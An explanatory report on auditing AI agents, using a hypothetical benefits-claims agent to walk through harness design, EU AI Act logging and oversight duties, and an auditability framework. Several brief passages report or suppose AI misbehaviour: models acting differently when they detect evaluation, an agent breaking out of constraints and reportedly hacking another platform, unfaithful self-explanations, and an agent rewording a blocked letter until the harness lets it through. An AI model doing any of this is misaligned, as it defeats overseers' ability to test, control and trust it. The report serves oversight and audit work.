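# Auditing AI agents: what regulators need from measurement, and whether controllability will be assessed as a property of the agent

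## AI agents and the questions an auditor asks about them

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling tools, with limited human supervision. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. A tool is other software that the model can use, such as a database search or an email account. The agent runs in a loop until the task ends or a limit stops it. In each cycle, the model reads its instructions and the results so far and proposes an action, then the surrounding software executes the action and returns the result to the model.

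Agents send messages, delete files and issue payments, so their mistakes can do harm before anyone has read the output. Auditing an agent means checking what it did against a stated rule, using evidence that other people can check. Auditors soon have trouble working out what a reported score shows about the agent and what caused a particular decision.

Definitions of "AI agent" vary. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines an agent broadly, as any system that wraps one or more model calls with external interaction. A single question and answer is the limiting case. The OECD's working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* collects the features that existing definitions mention most often. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the OECD paper distinguishes a single AI agent from "agentic AI", which generally means several coordinated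 agents pursuing complex goals over long periods.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the lawyers Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) draw the most useful distinction for audit purposes, between goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, and solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. The user decides what the agent should achieve and the agent works out how, so the people accountable for the result may be surprised by the method it chooses.

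### A claim at the benefits office

Suppose a public benefits office uses an agent to process claims. The agent reads each claim and retrieves the claimant's records, such as earnings and past awards. It then passes the relevant figures to a rules tool, a conventional program that applies the eligibility rules and returns a result. Finally, the agent writes and sends the decision letter.

A run is one pass through this work, and a trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's steps in a run: what the model read, which tool it called and with what values, what the tool returned, and what went into the letter. Engineers also call a trace a transcript or trajectory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent that books flights may finish with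 a message confirming the booking, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a letter can promise a payment that is not in the office's payment system.

Some of this is close to current practice. Code for America (2026), a non-profit that works on public services, announced a partnership with Anthropic on tools for caseworkers who administer SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. The tools will answer policy questions, review eligibility documents and draft letters, leaving the caseworker in charge of the case. Other projects involve AI more directly in the decision. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) mentions a Florida plan for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility, and reports advocates' warning that there is little evidence of safeguards. Ho, Martin and colleagues, in an article on the civil service, cite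 a state agency's claim that its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog in a month. An auditor would want to know where the rules the system learned can be read.

### Model, harness and deployed system

A claim that "the agent" is safe or accurate may be about the model, the model and its harness, or the whole system as the office runs it.

The model is the learned function that turns text into more text. A model developer trains it, usually not for any particular benefits office. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, permissions and instructions. It controls what the model sees, which tools the model may call, how the agent recovers from an error and when it must stop. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write the agent as H[M], a harness H applied to a model M, and distinguish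 what the model proposes from what the harness executes. If the model proposes sending a refusal letter, the harness may send it, block it or hold it for a caseworker.

The deployed system also includes the office's records, rules tool and settings, and the staff who look at the results. Under the EU AI Act, the company that develops the agent and places it on the market is the provider, and the office that uses it is the deployer.

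Results at one level do not carry over to the next. Zhang and colleagues combined four general-purpose harnesses with four models and tested the pairs on up to six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Across more than 52,000 runs, including some on other configurations, the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark. In older figures reported by the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23.2% of a set of software-repair tasks in one harness and 38.8% in another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that such a score cannot be credited to the model alone. For the benefits office, this means a developer's test of the model leaves the provider's product largely untested, and a provider's test of the product does not cover the office's own records.

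The terminology is inconsistent. Some authors use "scaffold" for the parts that engineers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that executes it, while *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for both because running systems keep rebuilding the scaffold during a run. An "evaluation harness" is the separate equipment that runs the tests. Reed and colleagues' terms also differ from those in the EU AI Act. They use "deployer" for an intermediary who adapts a model for a specific use and "user" for an organisation like the benefits office.

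Their account of the supply chain is still useful because it explains why no party can answer an auditor alone. Developers know the limitations of their models but not how customers will use them. The office knows its own use best but may never have heard of the failures that the developer found. The claimant, at the end of the chain, had no part in producing the decision and, in the benefits example, sees only a letter.

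### Who checks the agent, and when

Four kinds of checking apply to the benefits agent. People often use their names interchangeably, but they differ in who does them and what they produce.

| Activity | Who does it | When | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | The developer or provider, sometimes with outside testers | Before the first release and before each new version | Scores on prepared tasks |
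| Monitoring | The office, often with the provider's help | While the agent handles real claims | Alerts, trends and cases for review |
| Audit | A qualified party, preferably independent | At set intervals, or after a complaint or a major change | A verdict against a stated rule, with the evidence for it |
| Regulatory supervision | A public authority with legal powers | Throughout, and more closely after an incident | Demands for information, orders and penalties |

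An evaluation gives the system an input and grades what it does. For the benefits agent, the provider might prepare 200 invented claims with known correct answers and run each several times. The weakness of this method is that the claims are invented. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that most testing before release takes place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. They add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in service.

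Monitoring fills part of that gap. Rao and colleagues define it broadly, as any measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation. The word usually means watching a running system for signs that something needs attention. MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* reports that Brian Peltier, the chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, told a conference in June that agencies must keep testing agents and sampling their work in production.

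An audit has to reach a verdict, not just raise an alert as a monitor does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Their proposal covers the companies that build the most capable models and leaves out organisations that only deploy them. It still matters to the benefits office because they hold that an audit further down the chain is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model, which a local office has little power to arrange.

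Supervision is based on law, and EU law places duties on both providers and deployers. According to Reed and colleagues, regulation generally assumes that the people responsible for an activity can foresee and control its risks. This assumption is weaker for AI agents, whose risks are harder to foresee and to control.

### What a fall from 94% to 90% shows

The office's dashboard shows a compliance score, the share of the agent's runs that followed the rules. The score is 94% in March and 90% in April. The director asks the auditor whether the agent has got worse.

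The agent may have become less reliable, but if each figure rests on 100 runs, the difference is only four claims, and chance alone could produce it. April may also have brought harder claims, or the office may have changed how it grades runs. Even if the decline is real, the dashboard does not show where the fault lies. If the four steps succeed or fail independently and each succeeds 98.5% of the time, all four succeed in about 94% of runs. That total falls to about 90% if every step's success rate drops by one percentage point, or if only record retrieval gets worse and its rate drops to about 94%. In the first case the auditor would suspect something common to every step, such as a new model, and in the second a fault in the database connection.

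### Why the agent refused this claim

A claimant whose application failed wants to know why the office refused her, which she can't learn from the percentage. The refusal may have been correct. It may also have been wrong because the agent retrieved the file of someone with the same name, the model misread a monthly income as a weekly one, or the rules tool returned "entitled" and the letter reported the opposite.

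Causal attribution means establishing which step or component caused an outcome. The auditor has to work from records rather than ask the agent because, as Reed and colleagues note, a language model will produce a plausible account of its reasoning that has no necessary connection with the truth. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) discuss an agent that reads customer records and sends an email disclosing something it should not have. An investigator would ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They judge that most deployed agent systems cannot support a confident answer to any of these questions. Responsibility in particular tends to run from the user through the agent to a tool and the service behind it, and a log may show only the last of these.

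### Why a classifier is easier to audit

Benefits offices could use automated scoring long before agents existed. A typical classifier takes a fixed set of fields from a claim and returns one output, such as a probability of fraud. If the office has kept the field values and the version of the program, an auditor can usually rerun the case and get the same number, then change one field and see whether the output changes.

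An agent undermines this procedure in several ways. It takes many steps, and Anthropic observes that an early mistake can spread and compound through the later ones. If the agent uses the wrong file in the second step, it can do a correct calculation on the wrong person's earnings, and every later entry in the trace will look normal.

An agent's behaviour is also partly random. It can handle the same claim differently on two occasions and produce different letters, so one successful rerun does not prove that the original run went well. An average success rate also hides this inconsistency. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

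Outside tools also complicate a rerun. The records system will have changed by the time the auditor arrives, perhaps because the claimant has since reported a new job. Unless the trace includes what the agent originally retrieved, the auditor will be rerunning the agent on different information.

The versions also change. The developer updates the model, the provider rewrites an instruction in the harness, and the office amends the rules tool, and each may do so without telling the others. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. In the benefits office, the March and April scores may describe two different agents, and the agent the auditor tests in May may be a third that never handled the refused claim.

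### Whether the office could have stopped it

Suppose the refusal was wrong, and a caseworker noticed the wrong file on her screen before the run ended. An auditor who asks whether she could have held back the letter, or sent the agent back for the right file, is asking about controllability, the property of an AI system that allows a human or another external agent to intervene in its functioning.

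PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that more than half of US federal agencies are planning pilots of agentic AI, but fewer than a third have a documented procedure for a kill switch. Such a procedure is a property of the agency, and a delay that holds every outgoing letter in a queue for an hour is a property of the harness, but how the agent responds to an instruction to stop halfway through a run may depend on the model. Reed and colleagues list as a risk that an agent will break free of constraints that hinder it in reaching its goal, and they cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* about an OpenAI agent that hacked another company's platform.

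An auditor who looks for controllability in an office's procedures will interview staff and read manuals, and the finding will apply only to that office. If controllability is a property of the agent, the provider could test for it before release, and every office that bought the product could rely on the result, at least until a new version is released.

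## What regulators require providers and deployers to record

An auditor can examine only what the provider and the benefits office have kept, so audits depend heavily on what the law requires them to keep. The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed by use in Annex III. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, so it covers the claims agent. Most of these duties do not begin until 2 December 2027.

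According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, classification depends on what a system does, not whether it is called an agent. Article 6(3) exempts a system that does not materially influence decisions, but the author doubts that many providers could show this for an agent that acts autonomously on its tools' output. An agent that only summarised claims for a caseworker would be more likely to qualify.

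The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the word "agentic" to the Act in July 2026. The word appears in a list of technologies that notified bodies, the outside assessors, use when they apply for official designation. Among the systems in Annex III, the list covers only biometric ones. The provider of a claims agent would therefore assess its own compliance before release, and an auditor may be the first outsider to look at the file.

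The office should also check that it is only a deployer. If it configures a general-purpose assistant to decide claims, Article 25 can make the office the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The office would then have to document a product that it did not build and cannot inspect.

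### Technical documentation

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives the authorities the information they need to check it. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, lists the minimum it must contain.

An auditor investigating the fall from 94% to 90% would probably start with the version history. The provider must identify the version of the system, explain how it relates to earlier versions, and describe the relevant changes it has made over the system's life. The file should include any update the provider released at the end of March, but it may not include the office's own amendment to its rules tool, because the annex only requires the provider to describe its own changes.

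Changes to the underlying model are also a problem, since the model usually comes from another company. Article 25(4) partly addresses this by requiring the provider and its suppliers of models, tools and components to set out in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider needs in order to comply. The exemption for free and open-source tools and components does not cover general-purpose models. Whether a model developer has to announce every update will depend on the wording of the agreement.

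Annex IV also requires the provider to name the metrics it used for accuracy and robustness, explain why they suit the system, and include test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also give the degree of accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. An auditor can therefore ask, for example, who signed the report behind a reported score of 94%, which claims the test used, and whether the agent did worse on self-employed claimants.

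The annex sets no pass mark, minimum number of runs or margin of error. A provider that tested 20 claims once each could fill in the same headings as one that tested 2,000 claims repeatedly. Smaller companies, including start-ups, may use a simplified form that the Commission has to produce.

The technical file required by Article 11 is meant for national authorities and notified bodies. The article gives the claimant no right to see it, and an auditor hired by the office would need the provider's consent or a clause in the purchase contract. The office should negotiate that clause before it buys the agent.

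### Automatic logs

The documentation describes the product, and the logs record what it did. In the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs have to serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider to monitor its product after release;
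- helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

The three purposes do not include resolving an individual complaint. A log of error rates and version changes could arguably serve all three and still leave out the file that the agent retrieved for the refused claimant. But Article 12 also requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and this agent's purpose is to process individual claims. The auditor can therefore argue that someone should be able to follow one claim through the log from start to finish. This is a good argument, but a provider could dispute it because the article does not list the events that a claims system must record.

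Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For the claims agent, the auditor can demand proof that logging is automatic and ask which events it covers. Article 12 does not expressly require the logs to include the values sent to the rules tool, the model version or the text of the letter.

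Article 12 sets no format either, and it does not require protection against tampering. A Help Net Security piece argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could alter it undetected. It proposes signing each entry with a key that the agent does not hold and chaining the entries together, so that changing one breaks the chain. Its author, who is building a tool that does this, goes too far, because an auditor could still compare an unprotected log with the payment system and the letters that claimants received. But he is right that a provider can meet the wording of Article 12 with a log that its own staff could edit.

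### How long the logs survive

*Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, places the same duty on deployers. In both cases, other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, may provide otherwise.

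Six months is short for a benefits dispute. Suppose the agent refuses a claim in January and the claimant's appeal reaches an auditor in August. If the office kept records for only the minimum period, it may have deleted the trace in July. The auditor could argue that an "appropriate" period for a benefits decision must cover the time for appeal, but the office would be much safer setting that period in advance.

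Each duty also covers only logs under the party's control. An agent's records may be spread over several companies. The office has the case file, the provider runs the harness, and the model developer may hold the only copy of what the model received and returned. If the developer is neither the provider nor the deployer of the claims agent, neither retention rule applies to it, so the provider would have to secure those records by contract.

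A retention policy alone will not satisfy an auditor. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An auditor can test both by choosing a claim from five months ago and asking for its log.

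### Instructions and human oversight

The office can only use a log it understands. Article 13 (reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13*) requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions, including an explanation of how to collect and interpret the logs, which Help Net Security compares to a technical integration guide. The auditor can ask for the instructions and check whether the office followed them. If a caseworker cannot tell from the instructions whether "no record found" means that the claimant has no earnings or that the database timed out, the provider may have breached Article 13.

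*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, deals with the caseworker's power to act. It requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the office to put in place, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies, and interpret, disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

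An auditor could ask for a demonstration. The office would start a test claim, give the agent the wrong person's file and have a caseworker try to stop the letter. But the Act does not specify how quickly the agent must stop, how often anyone should test the button, or what a safe state means for a half-finished claim. If the agent has already cancelled a payment but has not yet sent the letter that explains why, stopping it there could leave the claimant without money or an explanation. The Act requires all of these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives the provider some room to argue for less.

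The office has its own duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor the agent and, if it has reason to think the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. As a public authority, it may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database.

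IAPP asks for more than an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. It wants the name of the reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the event that triggers intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. An auditor could use this evidence to check whether the caseworker who saw the wrong file had the authority to hold back the letter.

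### The claimant's right to an explanation

All of these duties are owed to authorities or to the office. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, gives the claimant a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only when the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the claimant considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A refusal of benefits would normally qualify.

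The office has to answer, even if only the provider understands the agent. The article sets no format or deadline, and does not require the office to give the cause of an error. In the wrong-file case, the office could explain that the agent retrieved the earnings records, that the rules tool compared them with the income limit, and that the earnings were too high. That explanation would cover the agent's role and the main elements of the decision, but the claimant would not learn from it that the earnings belonged to someone else.

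BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) would set a higher standard. BEUC, a European federation of consumer organisations, says the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. To meet that standard, the office would at least have to show the claimant which earnings it used, so that she could recognise the mistake. This is a sensible reading of "meaningful", although BEUC campaigned for the right to an explanation.

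Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Before the Act was adopted, a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, discussed what the article adds if the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to an explanation. The author concludes that the article can still be useful, partly because its wording is more explicit. A claimant would be wise to cite both laws.

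### When the EU duties begin

Nearly all of these requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the duties on documentation, logging, instructions, oversight and retention. These sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, such as the claims agent, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with regulated products. Guides written before July, including Help Net Security's, still give the old date.

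According to Recital 40 of the amending regulation, the date was changed because standards, common specifications, alternative guidance and the establishment of national authorities were all late. Legislators concluded that keeping the old date would jeopardise the effective application of the rules and risk significantly higher costs.

The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the starting date as 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation applies more than a year before the duty to keep the logs that might support one. The duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system is in Article 26, so it also starts in December 2027. Until then, a claimant may have a right to an explanation without knowing that an AI system was involved.

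The right is also less certain than the date suggests. It covers decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6, which makes those systems high-risk, has been postponed. The office could argue that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. The claimant could reply that Annex III already lists benefits systems and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had meant to. The claimant seems to have the better argument because the postponement names specific sections, but a court may have to decide.

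Under the transitional rule in Article 111(2), the regulation applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the rule could also delay Article 86.

If the office starts using its agent in 2026 and the design stays the same, the logging duties might not apply to it until 2030. Under recital 39, this grace period applies to the type and model of the system, so the provider could keep selling the same product to other offices after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. But agents change often, and a new model or set of tools could well count as a significant change, after which the provider would have to comply in full. A provider that wants to stay within the grace period therefore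 has a reason to describe its updates as minor.

### The missing technical standards

Standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight, and the draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 24970 covers the logging of AI systems. Help Net Security reported in spring 2026 that neither was complete, and in July the European Union was still citing late standards as a reason for postponement. Following an international standard creates no presumption of compliance with the Act unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard.

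Without a harmonised standard, Annex IV requires the provider to describe in detail the solutions it used instead. The auditor would then have to judge each provider's own logging design, and two offices with similar agents could have logs that are hard to compare.

The July amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a harmonised template for the post-market monitoring plan, in which the provider explains how it will track its product's performance after release. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers can adapt the plan to their own organisations, but supervisors will find it harder to compare plans.

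### Who can demand the records

An auditor working for a public authority has much stronger powers than one hired by the office. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act in most cases. If the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the agent built on it, the European Commission's AI Office supervises that company instead, with some exceptions.

Within this remit, the European Union's AI Office can order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them. It can inspect premises, appoint independent auditors and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, which could preserve a log beyond six months if the order arrives before the log is deleted.

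The AI Office's exclusive powers extend to the benefits office only if the benefits office is also the provider or part of the same undertaking. A complaint about one refused claim could therefore involve two supervisors, with the AI Office examining the product and a national authority examining how the benefits office used it.

Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights a separate way to obtain documentation. If an equality body suspected that the agent refused disabled claimants more often than others, it could request the relevant documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or the office where necessary.

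### Financial supervisors in the United States and elsewhere

Banks have had to document and validate their models for much longer than benefits offices have. In the United States, the main guidance on the risks of relying on models was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. Under it, regulators expected banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent staff challenge them, and document each one well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked. On 17 April 2026 the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. They also promised a request for information, a formal invitation to banks and the public to submit evidence and views.

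Specific guidance therefore still applies to a conventional credit-scoring model but not to an agent that assesses the same loan application. Although a bank must run its business safely whatever software it uses, its auditor has no agreed list of documents to ask for when the model is an agent.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published a *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* in 2026, and a legal bulletin on Mondaq summarises what supervisors may ask of firms. The toolkit lists recordkeeping among its areas of focus and warns that complexity can make it harder to diagnose the root causes of incidents. It adds that when agents are used, interactions between components could lead to unexpected behaviour or cascading failures.

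Its most useful contribution is a four-level scale of human involvement. With a human in control, the system cannot act by itself, as when a caseworker chooses whether to use a draft. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after someone approves, as when a letter needs a signature before it goes out. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless someone objects, as when a letter waits in a queue for an hour before it goes out. At the last level, no human is involved.

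This scale is more precise than Article 14, which requires effective oversight without setting a level. An auditor could ask the office which level it claims for each action and then check the traces. If the office claims that a human approves every refusal, but the approvals arrive two seconds after the drafts, the caseworker is probably not reading the drafts. The toolkit warns that human overseers can rely too much on AI and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately. It is guidance for supervisors and does not bind a benefits office, although the office could use the scale.

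### American rules for model developers

Much of the recent American activity on AI audits concerns model developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to publish their safety protocols and report serious safety incidents to the state. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

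Two California bills have addressed who should check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. AB 1405 proposed a state enrolment scheme for AI auditors, which would let buyers of audits find out who offers them.

The federal approach is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that broke it by withholding records from its auditor would not be breaking the law.

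For the claims agent, rules like these help indirectly. A developer's safety protocol may help the provider choose a model, and an audit of the developer could make the provider's own documentation more credible. Neither would show an auditor which file the agent opened before it refused a particular claim.

The table shows how the main duties would affect the claims agent, and also lists the American and international measures. The EU dates apply to systems new to the market. Older systems intended for public authorities may have until 2 August 2030.

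| Rule | Who must do what | For whom | From when | Record, score, cause or intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider documents the system, its versions, metrics and signed tests | National authorities and notified bodies | 2 December 2027 | Record and score |
| Article 12 | Provider builds in automatic logging | Provider and office, for monitoring | 2 December 2027 | Record |
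| Article 13 | Provider supplies instructions for use | Office | 2 December 2027 | Record |
| Article 14 | Provider makes oversight and interruption possible | Caseworkers in charge of the agent | 2 December 2027 | Working means of intervention |
| Articles 19 and 26(6) | Provider and office keep the logs they control for at least six months | Mainly authorities and auditors | 2 December 2027 | Record |
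| Article 26(2) and (5) | Office assigns competent overseers, monitors the agent and suspends it if it presents a risk | People affected by the agent | 2 December 2027 | Working means of intervention |
| Article 86 | Office explains the agent's role and the main elements of the decision | Claimant | 2 August 2026, with its scope open to dispute | Explanation, but not expressly the cause of an error |
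| US banking guidance | Banks manage the risks of conventional models | Banking supervisors | 17 April 2026 | Nothing specific to agents |
| IOSCO toolkit | Supervisors ask firms about human involvement, records and risks | Securities regulators | 2026, not binding | Record and intervention |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers publish safety protocols and report incidents | The state and the public | 1 January 2027 | Record |
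| White House accord | Signatories adopt internal controls and use an external auditor | No enforcing authority | 29 September 2026, voluntary | Audit of the company |

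## Auditability and how it differs from monitoring

A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to reach a verdict. A provider can comply with the EU's logging rules and still leave an auditor unable to tell whether the claims agent broke a rule when it refused a claim. A log that suits the engineers who keep the agent running may lack the one field needed to settle a complaint.

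Nian and colleagues distinguish auditability from accountability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible if it did not. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events, checking them against the policy and assigning responsibility. Auditability makes that work possible, and the provider has to build it in before anything goes wrong. If the office hires an auditor after a wrongful refusal, even an excellent one cannot reconstruct a step that left no evidence.

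They claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to a tautology under their definitions, but too strong in the ordinary legal sense of accountability, because a regulator can hold an organisation responsible without knowing which component failed. Reed and colleagues describe an automated scoring system at the Dutch tax authority that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence. The regulator did not need better records to assign blame, but such records help an office find a fault, correct it and identify the other claimants it affected.

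### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues define a defensible verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is whether the action complied with a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the record's protection against alteration.

A complete verdict on the claims agent might be that it sent a refusal letter (s) on its second attempt, after the harness had blocked an earlier draft (c). This broke the rule that a caseworker must approve every refusal (ν). The retry function in the provider's harness was responsible (r), and the evidence is a log with a digital signature on every entry (σ).

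Each part depends on a different quality of the record, called a dimension. The dimension behind σ is evidence integrity. The other four depend on it because an auditor cannot rely on entries that someone may have changed. Each of those four has two metrics.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Is the evidence there? | How good is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions with any entry in the record | Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
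| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of the run's phases that the record identifies | Gap burden: total length of the missing phases, in steps or time |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of the rules that the record can settle | Audit detection latency: delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
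| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility | Attribution chain depth: average length of the chain that the auditor can recover |

Suppose a run contains six relevant actions and the log has entries for five of them. The action coverage rate is 5/6, or about 83%. If an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct each action (the caller, the values sent, the values returned and the time) and the log has only the caller and the time, record fidelity is 50%. A log could have full coverage but low fidelity if it recorded every query the agent made to the records system but not whose file came back.

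Lifecycle coverage matters because the same action can be innocent or suspicious depending on what preceded it. If the log contains only the letter the agent sent, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent reworded a blocked letter until it passed. Gap burden matters because a log with 90% phase coverage could be missing one step or a thousand.

In the benefits office, the chain of responsibility might run from the database connector back through the agent to the caseworker who started the run. A log that identifies only the connector scores zero for completeness, however many calls it contains. Even with a full chain, finding out which step changed the outcome requires causal analysis.

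Most of these metrics are easier to define than to measure. To calculate the action coverage rate, someone has to know which actions the log missed. The provider can arrange this in a test, but once the agent is in service, the auditor would need a second source, such as the records system's own list of queries. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phases, because a missing approval phase may mean that nobody gave approval or that nobody recorded it. They suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase but leave the problem open.

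A run counts as auditable if it meets a chosen threshold for integrity and for each metric that shows whether the evidence exists and is sufficient. Detection latency and chain depth are not part of the test. The paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so two auditors could disagree about whether the same log passes.

### When the record cannot settle the question

A compliance check usually has two possible results. Nian and colleagues add a third, "undecidable", for cases in which the record lacks something the rule depends on. They apply it to structural policies, which are rules a program can check, such as one requiring prior approval for a tool.

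Under Proposition 1, a policy is undecidable if a field needed to decide it is missing from every relevant record in the run, because a decision requires each necessary field to appear in at least one of those records. The paper says that this is not a deep result, but it means that one omission from the design of a log can make a whole class of rules uncheckable.

Suppose the office requires a caseworker to approve each refusal before the letter goes out. The agent's log contains 10,000 tool calls, with the time, the tool, and the values sent and returned, but has no field for approval. The auditor can count the refusals and see what the rules tool returned for each one, but she cannot tell whether a caseworker approved any of them. More entries in the same format would not help. She could check approval for every later claim if the log had a field for the caseworker's name and the time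 of approval.

The proposition applies only to the evidence the auditor already has. She may find approvals in the office's email or case-management system and add them to the record. The rule is also stricter than real investigations, in which people draw inferences, for example from a refusal sent a tenth of a second after the agent drafted it.

Undecidable cases can also distort the office's compliance score. Suppose 90 of 100 runs complied, six broke a rule and four are undecidable. The score is 94% if the office counts the undecidable runs as compliant and 90% if it counts them as failures. Changing this convention could therefore account for the whole fall between March and April, even if the agent behaved identically in both months. The auditor should ask for the three counts separately.

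Many important rules are not structural. No one can check mechanically, from a field alone, whether a letter explains a refusal clearly, and Nian and colleagues leave such questions outside their framework for now. The law has many similar standards, such as reasonable care. Reed and colleagues point out that judges apply these standards to people by imagining what they themselves would have done in the same position, which they cannot do for an AI system. The researchers propose that, for now, an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, so that experienced people can give evidence about it. An experienced caseworker could say whether she would have asked for a missing payslip before refusing the claim, provided the trace shows her what the agent knew.

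### Whether five dimensions are enough

Nian and colleagues argue for five dimensions on the grounds that each part of the verdict needs exactly one. They consider several candidates for a sixth, placing timeliness under detection latency and interpretability mostly under record fidelity, and treating privacy as a limit on how people collect evidence. They admit they have no formal proof that the list is complete. They also assume the form of the verdict, and someone with a different question about a decision may need other evidence.

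*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a record with six groups of properties: the context of the decision, its logic, the boundaries between systems, indicators of the decision's quality, any human override, and timing with cryptographic protection. Much of this overlaps with the five dimensions. For example, a human override fits under lifecycle coverage as a phase of the run.

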